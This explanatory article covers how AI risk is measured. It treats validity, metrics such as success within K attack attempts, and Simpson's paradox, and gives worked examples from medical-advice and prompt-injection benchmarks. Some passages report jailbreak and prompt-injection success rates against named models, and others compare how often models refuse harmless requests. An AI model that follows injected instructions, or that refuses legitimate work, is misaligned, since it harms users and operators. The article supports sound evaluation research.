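# Comparing AI risk measurements across metrics, subsets and settings, and testing whether the comparisons are valid

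## What an AI risk measurement claims

An AI risk measurement is a number that represents how often, or how badly, an AI system does a particular kind of harm, such as helping a user write malware or recommending the wrong drug. Evaluators give the system a set of test cases, decide whether each response counts as a failure, and summarise the results, usually as the share of cases failed. Developers consult these numbers before releasing a model, and buyers use them to choose between models. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, says that metrology, the science of measurement, is new to AI risk and that existing methods generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. It lists quantitative risk assessment for AI as an important open area of research.

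Suppose two language models take the same safety test, and model A fails 40% of the cases while model B fails 65%. The conclusion that A is safer depends on several steps beyond comparing the two percentages.

### Three kinds of claim

The percentages alone support a descriptive claim, that B failed more often than A on these cases, scored in this way. This claim is indisputable unless the arithmetic is wrong, but few people need it, because a hospital or a regulator wants to know about cases that were not in the test. The claim that B would also fail more often on new cases of the same kind is inferential. The claim that A is safer is evaluative, because it adds the judgement that avoiding this kind of failure is what safety means, or at least a fair sign of it.

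Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, draw these distinctions with an invented clinical trial in which 40% of patients on the standard treatment and 65% on a new one are alive after three years. Those figures are facts about the people in the trial. A doctor who concludes that the new treatment saves more lives is generalising to patients who never enrolled. Calling it the better treatment also requires deciding that three-year survival is the right measure, regardless of side effects or price.

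Statisticians call the quantity in the wider population the estimand, and the number that they compute from a sample the estimate. Let s(x) be 1 if a model's response to case x truly is a failure, and 0 if it is not. The estimand is then

α = P[s(x) = 1], for a case x drawn at random from the population.

Evaluators have neither the whole population nor s. They have n test cases and a judge J, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure, so what they compute is the estimate

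a = [J(x₁) + J(x₂) + … + J(xₙ)] / n.

Someone who compares 40% with 65% wants to compare α for model A with α for model B, and the two percentages are only evidence about those values. The evidence can mislead because the sample was unlucky or unrepresentative, or because J and s disagree. On a test of twenty cases, 40% and 65% are 8 and 13 failures, and chance alone could easily produce that gap. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, the US standards institute, likewise distinguishes, for benchmarks in general, accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy across the broader universe of similar questions, and calculates the two differently. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that only 16% of the 445 benchmark articles Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare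 results.

An estimand specifies a population as well as a failure. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla et al., 2024) proposes that evaluators state every task in one form: measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population. Its example is the prevalence of stereotyping in a search assistant's answers to typical users. Sampling queries from people deliberately attacking the assistant would vastly overestimate that prevalence. Likewise, Model B's 65% could be a sound estimate for attackers but far too high for everybody else.

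### From a concept to a number

An evaluative claim needs a link between a word like "safe" and a percentage. Political scientists needed the same kind of link for words like "democracy", and *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) divided it into four levels. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapted this scheme to generative AI. The top level is the background concept, the full range of meanings that people attach to a term. A researcher narrows that range to a systematized concept, an explicit definition that ties the term to observable things. The measurement instrument applies the definition through annotation guidelines, scoring rules, classifiers and a formula for combining the results. The measurements are the numbers the instrument produces.

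Harmful medical advice is a good example because a large study of it spells out most of its measurement choices. The background concept is broad. Advice can injure a patient, frighten her, cost her money or override her wishes, and it can also cause harm by leaving something out.

In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues defined harm as potential medical harm to the patient if a clinician followed the advice as a complete consultation. They counted errors of commission (recommending something inappropriate) and errors of omission (failing to recommend something the patient needs), and told their raters to ignore financial harm and harm to the health system. They have since revised the benchmark with 2026 models. *No-Harm-Jury: A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) uses a wider definition, with seven dimensions that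 include psychological, autonomy and economic harm. Because the definitions differ, a model could do well on one benchmark and badly on the other even if neither benchmark is flawed.

The definition of harm can determine which system ranks as safest. Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary adviser that never recommends anything. It would be perfectly safe if only harmful recommendations counted, but their definition also counts harmful omissions. Under that definition, the adviser had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any language model they tested.

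Their instrument starts from rubrics. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, and physicians condensed the proposals into 4,249 options, such as a particular blood test or antibiotic. Three physicians then independently rated each option on a nine-point scale. An adviser should recommend any option that scores 7 or more, and leaving it out is a harm of omission. Recommending an option that scores 3 or less is a harm of commission. Scores in between carry no harm. Scores of 1 and 9 correspond to severe harm, 2 and 8 to moderate harm, and 3 and 7 to mild harm. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and is otherwise lowered one grade. A majority rule would have left every model's severe-error rate the same or higher.

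The measurements are the last level. Across 20 language models and 4 clinical tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%.

Separating the levels shows what a disagreement is about. A patients' group that objects to the exclusion of financial harm is disputing the systematized concept, and it doesn't need to understand the scoring code to do so. A physician who thinks the rubric for a kidney case omits an essential test is disputing the instrument. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument, which leaves the definition to whoever does the scoring. They cite two stereotyping benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, whose crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a social group is a stereotype.

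### What a single score hides

Producing the 24.6% figure required at least five decisions, and a different choice on any of them could have changed it.

The metric is the rule that turns observed behaviour into a number. Here it is the share of cases with a severe error. The study's primary metric, however, is a severity-weighted F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how much of what the system recommended was right) and recall (how much of what it should have recommended it did). A terse system with precision 0.9 and recall 0.5 scores higher on precision than a fuller one with 0.7 on both, but lower on F1 (0.64 against 0.70).

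A slice is a subset of the test cases. Wu and colleagues took ten cases from each of ten specialties, so a rate over all 100 cases gives allergy the same weight as cardiology, regardless of how many patients each specialty sees. They also made 1,000 variants of the cases by changing details that should not affect the advice. Every model did worse on the variants, so a report on the original cases alone would have overstated how well the models perform.

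The setting consists of the conditions under which the test runs: prompt format, tools, surrounding software, safeguards and number of attempts. A prompt that encouraged complete recommendations raised the scores of general-purpose models but lowered those of the clinical tools, possibly because the tools already contained careful instructions from their makers.

The judge in this study is a pair of language models. One matches the advice against the rubric, and the other reviews the match. Wu and colleagues found the judge very strict. It often scored an action as omitted when the advice implied the action without stating it. This matters because omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors in the study.

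The last element is the target system, meaning the model together with its settings and surrounding software. The clinical tools in the study search medical references before they answer, so their scores reflect the model, search engine and library together. Adding a human creates a different system. In a randomised study of 101 physicians, those with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those without AI, but scored below leading models working alone, partly because they left out good recommendations that the model had given them.

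A published risk score usually reflects one combination of metric, subset and setting, or an average of several. HELM Safety, for example, averages five benchmarks into a single score that readers commonly take as a measurement of model safety, as *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) points out.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result, and validity is the degree to which the result reflects what the evaluator set out to measure. The physicians who rated the NOHARM options were fairly reliable, with all three scores within two points of each other for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. But a judge that always reads an implied action as missing is also reliable, because it will return nearly the same number on every run. If a sensible reader would have taken the action as understood, that number will be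 too high every time, and more runs will not correct it. *EvalSafetyGap* treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

The literature commonly distinguishes several kinds of evidence for validity. Face validity is whether the definition and the test look reasonable to someone who inspects them, which makes it the easiest kind to check and the most subjective. Content validity is whether the test covers the important parts of the concept and leaves out what doesn't belong. Convergent validity is whether the scores agree with those from validated measures of the same or a similar concept. Predictive validity is whether the scores predict something outside the test that should be related to the concept. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure, which psychologists call a "construct". Many writers treat the other kinds as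 evidence for construct validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies convergent validity to 56 benchmarks, along with discriminant validity, which is whether scores on tests of different concepts are only weakly correlated.

NOHARM is better documented on these criteria than most benchmarks, though unevenly. For convergent evidence, the automated judge agreed with physicians at a weighted kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, while the physicians agreed with one another at 0.78. Content validity is more open to question, since the rubric could be missing an action that none of the eight models suggested. The test also consists of single exchanges, whereas a specialist would often go back to the patient's chart. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found the same single-exchange format in 68% of the safety benchmarks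 it surveyed. The scores measure potential harm, so establishing predictive validity would take a different study that tests whether they predict injuries to patients.

An instrument that is valid in one context may not be valid in another, and Wallach and colleagues insist that evaluators check validity again in each new context. For example, the NOHARM cases come from outpatient consultations between doctors, mostly about puzzling problems of low urgency. Wu and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for hospital inpatients or for straightforward visits.

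### When two numbers can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues consider a comparison of models A and B meaningful if the two estimands are comparable and each number is a valid measurement of its estimand.

They call the first condition conceptual coherence. The clinical trial would have failed it by comparing two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients took part. AI researchers have published an equivalent comparison of attack success rates (the share of harmful goals for which a test attack succeeded), in which one method had a single attempt per goal and the other had hundreds. The estimands must also bear on the claim. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine an evaluator who defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Two models' rates of such responses would be comparable but useless as evidence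 about safety.

The test protocol does not always make it obvious whether a comparison is coherent. In the NOHARM study, the prompt that helped general-purpose models made the clinical tools perform worse, so giving every system the same prompt can favour some of them. The alternative is to give each system the prompt that suits it best. Both designs are coherent, but the first compares behaviour under one instruction and the second compares what a careful clinic could get from each product. As a group, the clinical tools outscored the four leading general-purpose models under every prompt, so the choice of design did not change the main result. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in severe-error rates among the four clinical tools, so ranking those tools by that metric would be only a descriptive claim.

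Measurement validity, the second condition, can hold for one model and fail for the other. If the judge misreads B's answer style more often than A's, the two percentages will differ even if the models are equally safe. The NOHARM judge runs on Google's Gemini models, which raised the concern that it would favour answers resembling its own. Wu and colleagues compared several judges and found that those built on Claude and Gemini still gave their highest ratings to OpenAI's models.

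Using the same test on both models is therefore not enough to make their scores comparable. If B's developer had trained B on the test questions, B's score would no longer measure what A's does. Comparable scores also don't always require the same test. An evaluator comparing toxic speech in English and French across a Canadian service needs one definition of toxic speech but a separate procedure for each language, because a procedure made for English would mismeasure toxic speech in French.

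## Different metrics for the same risk

A test produces a log of responses, each with a verdict, and the evaluator has to choose a metric to turn the log into a number. Two evaluators who choose different metrics can publish different numbers from the same log, and even disagree about which model is safer, without either making a mistake. The table lists the main metrics. In the formulas, n is the number of cases, yᵢ is 1 if case i ends in failure and 0 if not, and vᵢ is the severity of the harm in case i, with 0 for no harm.

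| Metric | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Share of cases that end in failure | (1/n) Σ yᵢ |
| Mean severity | Average harm per case | (1/n) Σ vᵢ |
| Critical rate | Share of cases that reach the most severe grade | (number of cases with vᵢ in the top grade) / n |
| Worst case over conditions | Each case's lowest safety score in any condition, averaged over cases | (1/n) Σ minimum over c of score(i, c) |
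| Success within K attempts | Share of goals for which at least one of K attempts succeeds | (1/n) Σ maximum over k of y(i, k) |
| Attempts to first success | How long an attacker must keep trying | Median or mean of Tᵢ, the number of the first successful attempt |
| Increase over a baseline | Harm that the AI system adds | P(harm with AI) − P(harm without AI) |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Share of harmless requests that the model turns down | (harmless requests refused) / (all harmless requests) |

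### How often and how badly

A failure rate gives every failure the same weight, whether the response contains a rude remark or instructions for poisoning someone. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that read both text and images, uses a severity scale from 0 to 10. Scores of 1 to 3 mean minor, reversible harm, 4 to 6 irreversible but non-lethal harm, and 7 to 10 lethal or catastrophic harm. The paper reports the share of responses that are harmful and, separately, the average severity of those harmful responses.

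When average severity excludes harmless responses, it can rise even though the model has improved. This happens if a developer retrains the model so that it stops making mild mistakes but still makes all its severe ones.

Suppose that on 100 cases model A gives 10 harmful responses, all of severity 8, and model B gives 30, all of severity 3. A has the lower failure rate (10% against 30%) and the lower mean severity over all cases (0.8 against 0.9). B has the lower mean severity among harmful responses (3 against 8) and, if critical means severity 7 or more, the lower critical rate (0% against 10%). Someone who mainly fears a catastrophe would choose B, and someone who wants fewer harmful responses would choose A.

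Mean severity also treats the grades as amounts. It counts eight responses of severity 1 as exactly as bad as one response of severity 8, which a scale that only ranks harms does not justify. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for judging deployed language-model systems, avoids this problem by separating failures that can be priced from those that can't. A refund issued in error counts as an expected loss, the probability of the failure times its cost. A severe clinical error has no defensible price, so it is left out of the sum, and the operator instead sets a maximum probability for it that applies however useful the system is otherwise.

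A ceiling on the critical rate works the same way, but enforcing it requires a large test. If a critical failure occurs once in 1,000 cases, a test of 100 cases will contain none about nine times out of ten.

### The worst case over conditions

Evaluators often run the same cases under several conditions, such as different prompt formats. Suppose model A scores 90 out of 100 for safety in each of four conditions, while model B scores 100, 100, 100 and 70. B has the higher mean (92.5 against 90), but A has the higher worst-case score (90 against 70). If users are spread evenly over the four conditions, the mean describes their average experience. An attacker who can choose the condition will choose the one where B scores 70.

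"Worst case" can mean two things. An evaluator can average over cases within each condition and report the lowest average, as in this example. Worst-case aggregation instead takes each case's lowest result across conditions and then averages over cases, which can give a much lower score. If a model fails one case only in condition 1 and another only in condition 2, it scores 50% on these two cases in each condition, but 0% under worst-case aggregation.

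Both versions have a bias that the mean does not. The minimum of several noisy scores falls as the evaluator adds conditions, even if the model is unchanged and the new conditions are no harder. Suppose model A truly passes 90% of cases in every condition, and the evaluator runs 100 cases in each. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 3 points (√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03). The lowest of four such scores averages about 87, the lowest of ten about 85, and the lowest of twenty about 84. The effect is stronger for single cases. A model that passes a case 95% of the time, independently in each condition, passes it in all four conditions 81% of the time and in all twenty only 36% of the time.

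The minimum score can fall because the new conditions are harder and reveal a real weakness, or because of bad luck, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise note that, for attacks, a rate based on the best result from a set of options generally rises with the size of the set. Two worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if both models faced the same conditions, with the same number of cases and repeats in each. An evaluator can also use half of the runs to find the worst condition and the other half to score it, so that an unlucky run does not count twice.

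### Success within K attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

At p = 0.01, this gives 1% for one attempt, 10% for ten, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392.

The last figure comes from the mismatched comparison of attack success rates mentioned in the previous section. A published study had tested two attack methods on Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, and reported success rates of 0.89 for method A and 0.31 for method B. Chouldechova and colleagues worked through the experimental set-up and found that method A got 392 responses per goal, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while method B got one. With 392 responses, a goal that has only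 a 1% chance per response would almost always count as a success. Leaving aside the small effect of the scoring model, the two rates estimate different quantities:

α for method A = P(at least one of 392 responses achieves the goal)

α for method B = P(the single response achieves the goal)

The comparison therefore lacks conceptual coherence. Method A may still be better, but these rates are not evidence that it is. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test would let method B succeed on any of 392 variants too.

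They also reran parts of the research to measure how much of the reported success came from repetition. For each of 100 harmful requests, they drew 49 responses under each of 49 sampling configurations, which control how randomly a model picks its words. The success rate of a single response stayed near 0.2 in most configurations and changed only at the highest randomness, but the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose as randomness increased.

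With more randomness, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, and the average barely moved. Over 49 attempts, a 2% chance per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success, so those small increases added a great deal to the total.

In a second rerun, Chouldechova and colleagues checked the baseline in a survey of 17 attack methods. The survey gave each method about 50 attempts per goal but sampled only one response to each unmodified harmful request, which served as the baseline. For one Llama 2 model, that baseline success rate was 0.31. When Chouldechova and colleagues resampled the unmodified requests 50 times, at a high level of randomness, the rate was 0.83. The survey's best method had reached 0.88 on the same model, and most of the others had stayed below 0.6. The two rates, 0.83 and 0.88, are only roughly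 comparable because the judges differed, but a method that barely beats repeated sampling adds little. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports success within K attempts also report the success rate from sampling the unmodified requests K times. These models are too old for the rates to be a guide to current systems, but the problem of comparing many attempts with one applies to any model.

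Researchers use "Top-1" for at least two metrics. In some papers, it is the share of goals on which at least one attack in a set works. In others, it is the highest success rate that any single attack achieves over all goals. If three attacks each work on a different third of the goals, the "Top-1" rate is 100% under the first definition and 33% under the second. Researchers who choose the best attack using the same goals as for the final score also tend to overstate how well it will work on new goals.

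### When some cases are harder than others

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ assumes that every case has the same p. When p varies between cases, using the average p overestimates the result for any K above 1. Suppose each attack on model A has a 10% chance of success for every goal, while attacks on model B always work for one goal in ten and never for the rest. Both models have a 10% attack success rate on a single attempt, but after ten attempts the rate is 65% for A and still 10% for B.

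Published results on prompt injection, a common risk for AI agents, show this pattern. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. On a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. According to the model's system card, the technical report Anthropic released with it, Gray Swan collected the attacks from expert human testers and kept those that worked on several models. VentureBeat attributes the same three figures to coding environments, but Anthropic's coding test was separate, with success rates of 0.3% at one attempt and 10.0% at 200 when the model used extended thinking.

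If every attempt in the Gray Swan test had an independent 4.7% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% of the time within 100. The reported rate within 100 attempts is only 63%, so the chances must differ between cases. A simple mixture fits all three reported figures almost exactly if attacks never work in 37% of cases and each attempt has a 7.5% chance in the other 63%. It gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 34% within ten and 63% within 100.

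Other mixtures would fit too. If the remaining 37% of cases are truly immune, an attacker gains almost nothing by continuing past 100 attempts, but if they are merely difficult, the success rate will keep rising. Three points on a curve are too few to show which is true, or to justify extrapolating to 1,000 attempts. The shortfall also appears in VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, where the success rate is 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% within 200. If attempts were independent and had equal chances, success within 200 would be practically certain.

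Rankings can also depend on K. In Anthropic's chart of the Gray Swan results, which the programmer Simon Willison describes on his blog, Gemini 3 Pro has rates of 12.5%, 60.7% and 92.0% at one, ten and 100 attempts, and GPT-5.1 has 12.6%, 58.2% and 87.8%. The two models are effectively tied at one attempt, but GPT-5.1 is about four points better at 100.

Anthropic has since retired this benchmark because its models were close to the maximum score. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic reports results on a newer benchmark with different scenarios and attacks, so the new rates are not comparable with the old ones. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic points out that one attempt on Sol succeeded more often than 15 on Opus 5. This comparison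 is sound despite the unequal numbers of attempts, because extra attempts can only raise a success rate, and Opus 5 had the lower rate even with more attempts.

The same card gives two very different summaries of one experiment. In a coding test without extra safeguards, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. When Opus 5 used extended thinking, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%). After Anthropic added a safeguard that scans tool results for injected instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 had the lower rate per attempt (0.09% against 0.18% for Opus 5), but Opus 5 had fewer breached scenarios (4 against 5). The difference of one scenario may well be noise, but a reader who saw only one metric would have no reason to doubt the ranking.

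Safeguards can produce the same kind of disagreement. In the earlier card's computer-use test, safeguards cut the single-attempt rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking from 14.2% to 9.1%, but the rate within 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. The last two percentages match 12 and 13 of 14 scenarios, so the increase is again a single scenario.

The better metric depends on the attacker. VentureBeat contrasts a phishing campaign that reaches millions of people once each with a state that tries thousands of variations on a single target. The success rate for a single attempt is the better metric for the phishing campaign, while the state calls for the rate of success within K attempts. Anthropic describes its 200-attempt tests as deliberately permissive, since real attackers risk detection with each attempt and seldom know the exact target in advance.

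Even when K is the same, the choice of denominator can change which model looks safer. In tests of its browser extension, Anthropic counted successes as a percentage of the attacks each model encountered, because models take different routes through a website and may never reach some of the attacks. This gave 8.0% for Opus 4.5 and 13.8% for Sonnet 4.5 before safeguards. Suppose one model encounters 50 of 100 planted attacks and falls for 5, while another encounters all 100 and falls for 8. The second model looks safer as a percentage of attacks encountered (8% against 10%), but the first looks safer as a percentage of all attacks (5% against 8%). For the Opus 5 card, Anthropic avoided the issue by selecting environments in which the model always sees the attack.

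### Attempts and cost to the first success

An evaluator can count how many attempts it takes to succeed instead of fixing the number in advance. If T is the number of the first successful attempt, the share of cases with T ≤ K is the success rate within K attempts. The Opus 4.5 figures on the Gray Swan benchmark therefore imply a median between 10 and 100 attempts.

With a constant chance p, the mean of T is 1/p, so a 1% chance implies a mean of 100 attempts and a median of 69. If a model never gives way in some scenarios, the mean is infinite, and averaging over only the successes is misleading. Suppose model A gives way in all ten scenarios, each time on the 50th attempt, while model B gives way in one scenario on the 5th attempt and withstands all 200 attempts in the other nine. The average over successes is 50 for A and 5 for B, even though B is harder to attack. Any such average has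 to be reported with the share of scenarios in which the model withstood every attempt in the budget.

An attacker with limited money will care more about cost than about the number of attempts. The expected cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of succeeding. An attack that costs one cent per attempt and works 1% of the time costs $1 per success, while one that costs $5 per attempt and works half the time costs $10. Ranking the two by success rate alone would make the second look like the greater threat.

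Cost per success can favour a system that usually fails. Abbas and colleagues compare two ordinary systems, one that completes 20% of requests correctly at $0.01 per request and another that completes 90% at $0.10. The weaker system is cheaper per correct answer, at $0.05 against about $0.11. But if a correct answer is worth $1, the weaker system yields a net value of $0.19 per request and the stronger one $0.80. Abbas and colleagues advise reporting cost per correct answer only alongside the completion rate, or only among systems that meet a minimum rate. The same advice makes sense for attacks, since a cheap method may work on only a handful of goals. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures capability on a related scale of effort, the time horizon, which is the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time.

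### Increase over a baseline without AI

A model that recites textbook chemistry may fail a refusal test and still give a criminal nothing that a library would not. To measure what the model adds, an evaluator needs to know how people do without it:

increase = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI).

Researchers often call this quantity uplift. The cleanest way to measure it is to assign people at random to work with or without the model, as in the study of physicians in the previous section. Suppose 20% of novices complete a dangerous task using only a search engine, 22% with model A and 35% with model B. B adds far more risk than A, even if A complies with more harmful requests on a standard test.

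An evaluator can report the increase as a difference or a ratio, and the two can rank increases differently. A rise from 1% to 4% multiplies the risk by four but adds only 3 percentage points. A rise from 40% to 60% multiplies it by only 1.5 but adds 20 points. If the evaluator publishes the success rates of both groups, readers can calculate either measure.

Some tests measure a model's capability without a human baseline. For the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic had a version of the model with reduced safety training run two simulated political influence campaigns on social media. Its median scores at the highest difficulty were 23.5 and 26.0 out of 32. The fully trained model refused both tasks. It would therefore have a perfect result on a failure-rate metric, while the capability scores suggest what someone might get from it by defeating its training. Neither result measures an increase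 over a baseline, because no group of people attempted the campaigns without the model.

### Refusal of harmless requests

A model that refuses every request can look perfectly safe, so evaluators also measure how often it refuses harmless ones. The most useful harmless requests resemble harmful ones. For example, Anthropic's test of its coding agent includes requests for help checking a website for vulnerabilities.

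That test has 61 malicious prompts and 61 that are harmless or have legitimate uses, and Anthropic ran each ten times. Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of the malicious requests and Opus 5 refused 89.00%, so Sonnet 5 looks safer on refusals alone, though only by about two prompts out of 61. Opus 5 helped with more of the permitted requests, 99.82% against 91.55% for Sonnet 5.

Choosing between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 requires two more numbers: how common malicious requests are, and how much worse it is to help with one than to fail a legitimate user. If both errors counted equally, Opus 5 would make fewer of them unless more than 71% of requests were malicious. If only 1% were malicious, Sonnet 5 would be the better choice only if helping with a malicious request were more than about 240 times as bad as failing a legitimate one. That ratio might be reasonable for malware, but not for a mildly rude email.

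A model's failure rate can't be inferred from its refusal rate, because a model can misread a picture and give an irrelevant reply that is neither a refusal nor harmful. Shi and colleagues therefore score relevance, harm and refusal separately. Treating every non-refusal as a failure would overstate harm by including these irrelevant replies, while treating every harmless response as good behaviour would count the misreadings as successes.

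### What a report must state

VentureBeat's comparison of system cards includes a row for attack success at one attempt in coding, with 4.7% for Opus 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 5% for OpenAI's older o1. The 4.7% comes from the Gray Swan benchmark. The 89% comes from outside firms that tested GPT-5 before OpenAI patched it, and the 5% is a rate for malicious code. VentureBeat itself cautions that attack surfaces, attempt counts and success criteria differ between such figures. Readers can only discover a mismatch like this if the people who publish the rates also say how they calculated them. To make two rates comparable, a report has to state:

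- what the rate counts (attempts, goals or scenarios) and what it divides by, including whether cases that the model never reached are in the denominator;
- how many attempts each goal got, what changed between attempts, whether the attacker could learn from failures, and how the evaluator combined the results;
- which population of goals or requests the test represents, and whether the evaluator chose the attacks on the same goals that produced the final score;
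- what counts as a failure, which severity scale and threshold apply, and who or what acted as the judge;
- which version of the model the evaluator tested, with which settings and safeguards;
- for a worst-case score, how many conditions there were and how many runs in each;
- for an increase over a baseline, what tools the people without AI had.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers on attacks often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. They had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough to reanalyze.

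A log of every attempt would let readers calculate several of these metrics for themselves. If an evaluator made N interchangeable attempts on a goal and c of them succeeded, the estimated chance of at least one success in K attempts, for any K up to N, is

1 − C(N − c, K) / C(N, K),

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts out of N. With 2 successes in 200 attempts, the estimate for ten attempts is 9.8%. Averaging over goals then gives a rate that a reader can set beside another study's ten-attempt figure. The formula does not work for an attacker who learns from each failure, because the attempts are then no longer interchangeable. In that case the log must also record their order.

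## Breaking results down by risk category, language and user group

A disaggregated evaluation reports a metric separately for each subset of the test, such as a risk category, a language or a group of users. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, show why this matters with an example of 100 cases, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A case right and every B case wrong is 90% accurate overall but useless to group B.

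The overall failure rate is a weighted average. If slice g makes up a share w_g of the cases and has failure rate r_g, then

overall rate = Σ w_g r_g.

A system can fail often on a small subset of cases without raising its overall failure rate much. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's conversations are in English and 5% in Swahili, and it fails 1% of the English ones and 30% of the Swahili ones. Its overall failure rate is only 2.45%, but 61% of the failures are in Swahili conversations. If a new version failed 0.5% of the English conversations and 35% of the Swahili ones, the overall rate would fall to 2.2% even though Swahili speakers would be worse off.

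Medical researchers broke results down by group before AI researchers did. The US Food and Drug Administration requires separate clinical trial results by race, gender and age. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed including such breakdowns as a standard part of model cards, short documents that developers publish with their models.

### Who chooses the slices, and how

Developers know their system's parts and intended uses, and they can test it before release. Outside evaluators are more credible when the results are damning, but they usually see only the system's inputs and outputs. Barocas and colleagues note that outsiders ran most well-known disaggregated evaluations, perhaps because companies seldom publish their own.

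The choice of subsets determines which problems an evaluation can find. The *Gender Shades* study of three commercial gender classifiers found higher error rates for women with darker skin than for women overall or for people with darker skin overall. Separate breakdowns by gender and by skin tone would have understated the problem. But combined groups are often small. Women with darker skin made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two existing datasets, so the researchers built a new dataset from the websites of six national parliaments.

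User groups are harder to define than languages. An evaluator can ask people for their race or gender, rely on official records, or guess from something observable. Barocas and colleagues warn that guesses can be wrong and that they impose labels on people. Some people may also not want evaluators to collect this data, even for a test meant to help them.

A gap between groups can come from something other than group membership. NIST found that face-recognition systems failed to match two photos of the same person more often when the person was Asian than when the person was Black or white, but it noted that the time between the photos also differed between groups. A test of five speech-recognition systems avoided one such problem by comparing Black and white speakers saying the same words. Error rates were still higher for Black speakers, probably because of how the systems processed sound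 rather than what the speakers said.

### When the mix of cases differs

Differences in the mix of cases can even reverse a comparison. Suppose two models have the following results.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18 failures in 900 (2%) | 30 failures in 100 (30%) | 48 failures (4.8%) |
| Model B | 1 failure in 100 (1%) | 180 failures in 900 (20%) | 181 failures (18.1%) |

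Model B is safer on both easy and hard cases, but its overall failure rate is almost four times as high as A's because it was tested mostly on hard cases. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. On an equal mix of easy and hard cases, A would fail 16% and B 10.5%. If a share h of the cases is hard, A fails 2 + 28h percent and B fails 1 + 19h percent, so B's failure rate is 1 + 9h percentage points lower for any mix.

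This reversal can't happen when both models answer identical items with the same weights w_g, because a model with the lower rate in every slice must then have the lower total. The risk is in comparing logs from two deployments with different users, or counting only the cases each model reached.

Even when models are tested on the same items, their ranking can differ between subsets of those items. *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that read text and images on two sets of Korean prompts. One set adapts general risks from an English benchmark, and the other covers sensitive topics specific to Korea, such as false claims about the May 18 Democratic Uprising. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano had the lowest attack success rate on the general set, at 13.3%, compared with 29.4% for HyperCLOVA X THINK, from the Korean company Naver. HyperCLOVA had the lowest rate on the Korea-specific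 set, at 10.4%, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5 nano.

If the two sets count equally, GPT-5 nano has the lower average, 13.9% against 19.9%. But the Korea-specific set is much larger, so pooling all 14,135 prompts gives HyperCLOVA the lower average, 12.6% against 14.4%. How much each kind of risk matters is a judgment, and the number of prompts researchers happened to write is a poor basis for it. Refusals also complicate the comparison, since each model had the highest refusal rate on the set where it came first.

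### Safety results by language

Early results suggested that safety training in English barely carried over to some languages. As *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts, Yong, Menghini and Bach found in 2023 that translating unsafe prompts into languages with little training data raised their success rate against one model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%.

Recent gaps between languages are usually smaller and differ between models. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored 14 models on 670 English prompts and on a sample of 2,680 prompts in four languages. Two models got a perfect score of 1, the safest possible, on both. The other 12 averaged 0.03 lower on the four-language sample, though three of them did slightly better on it.

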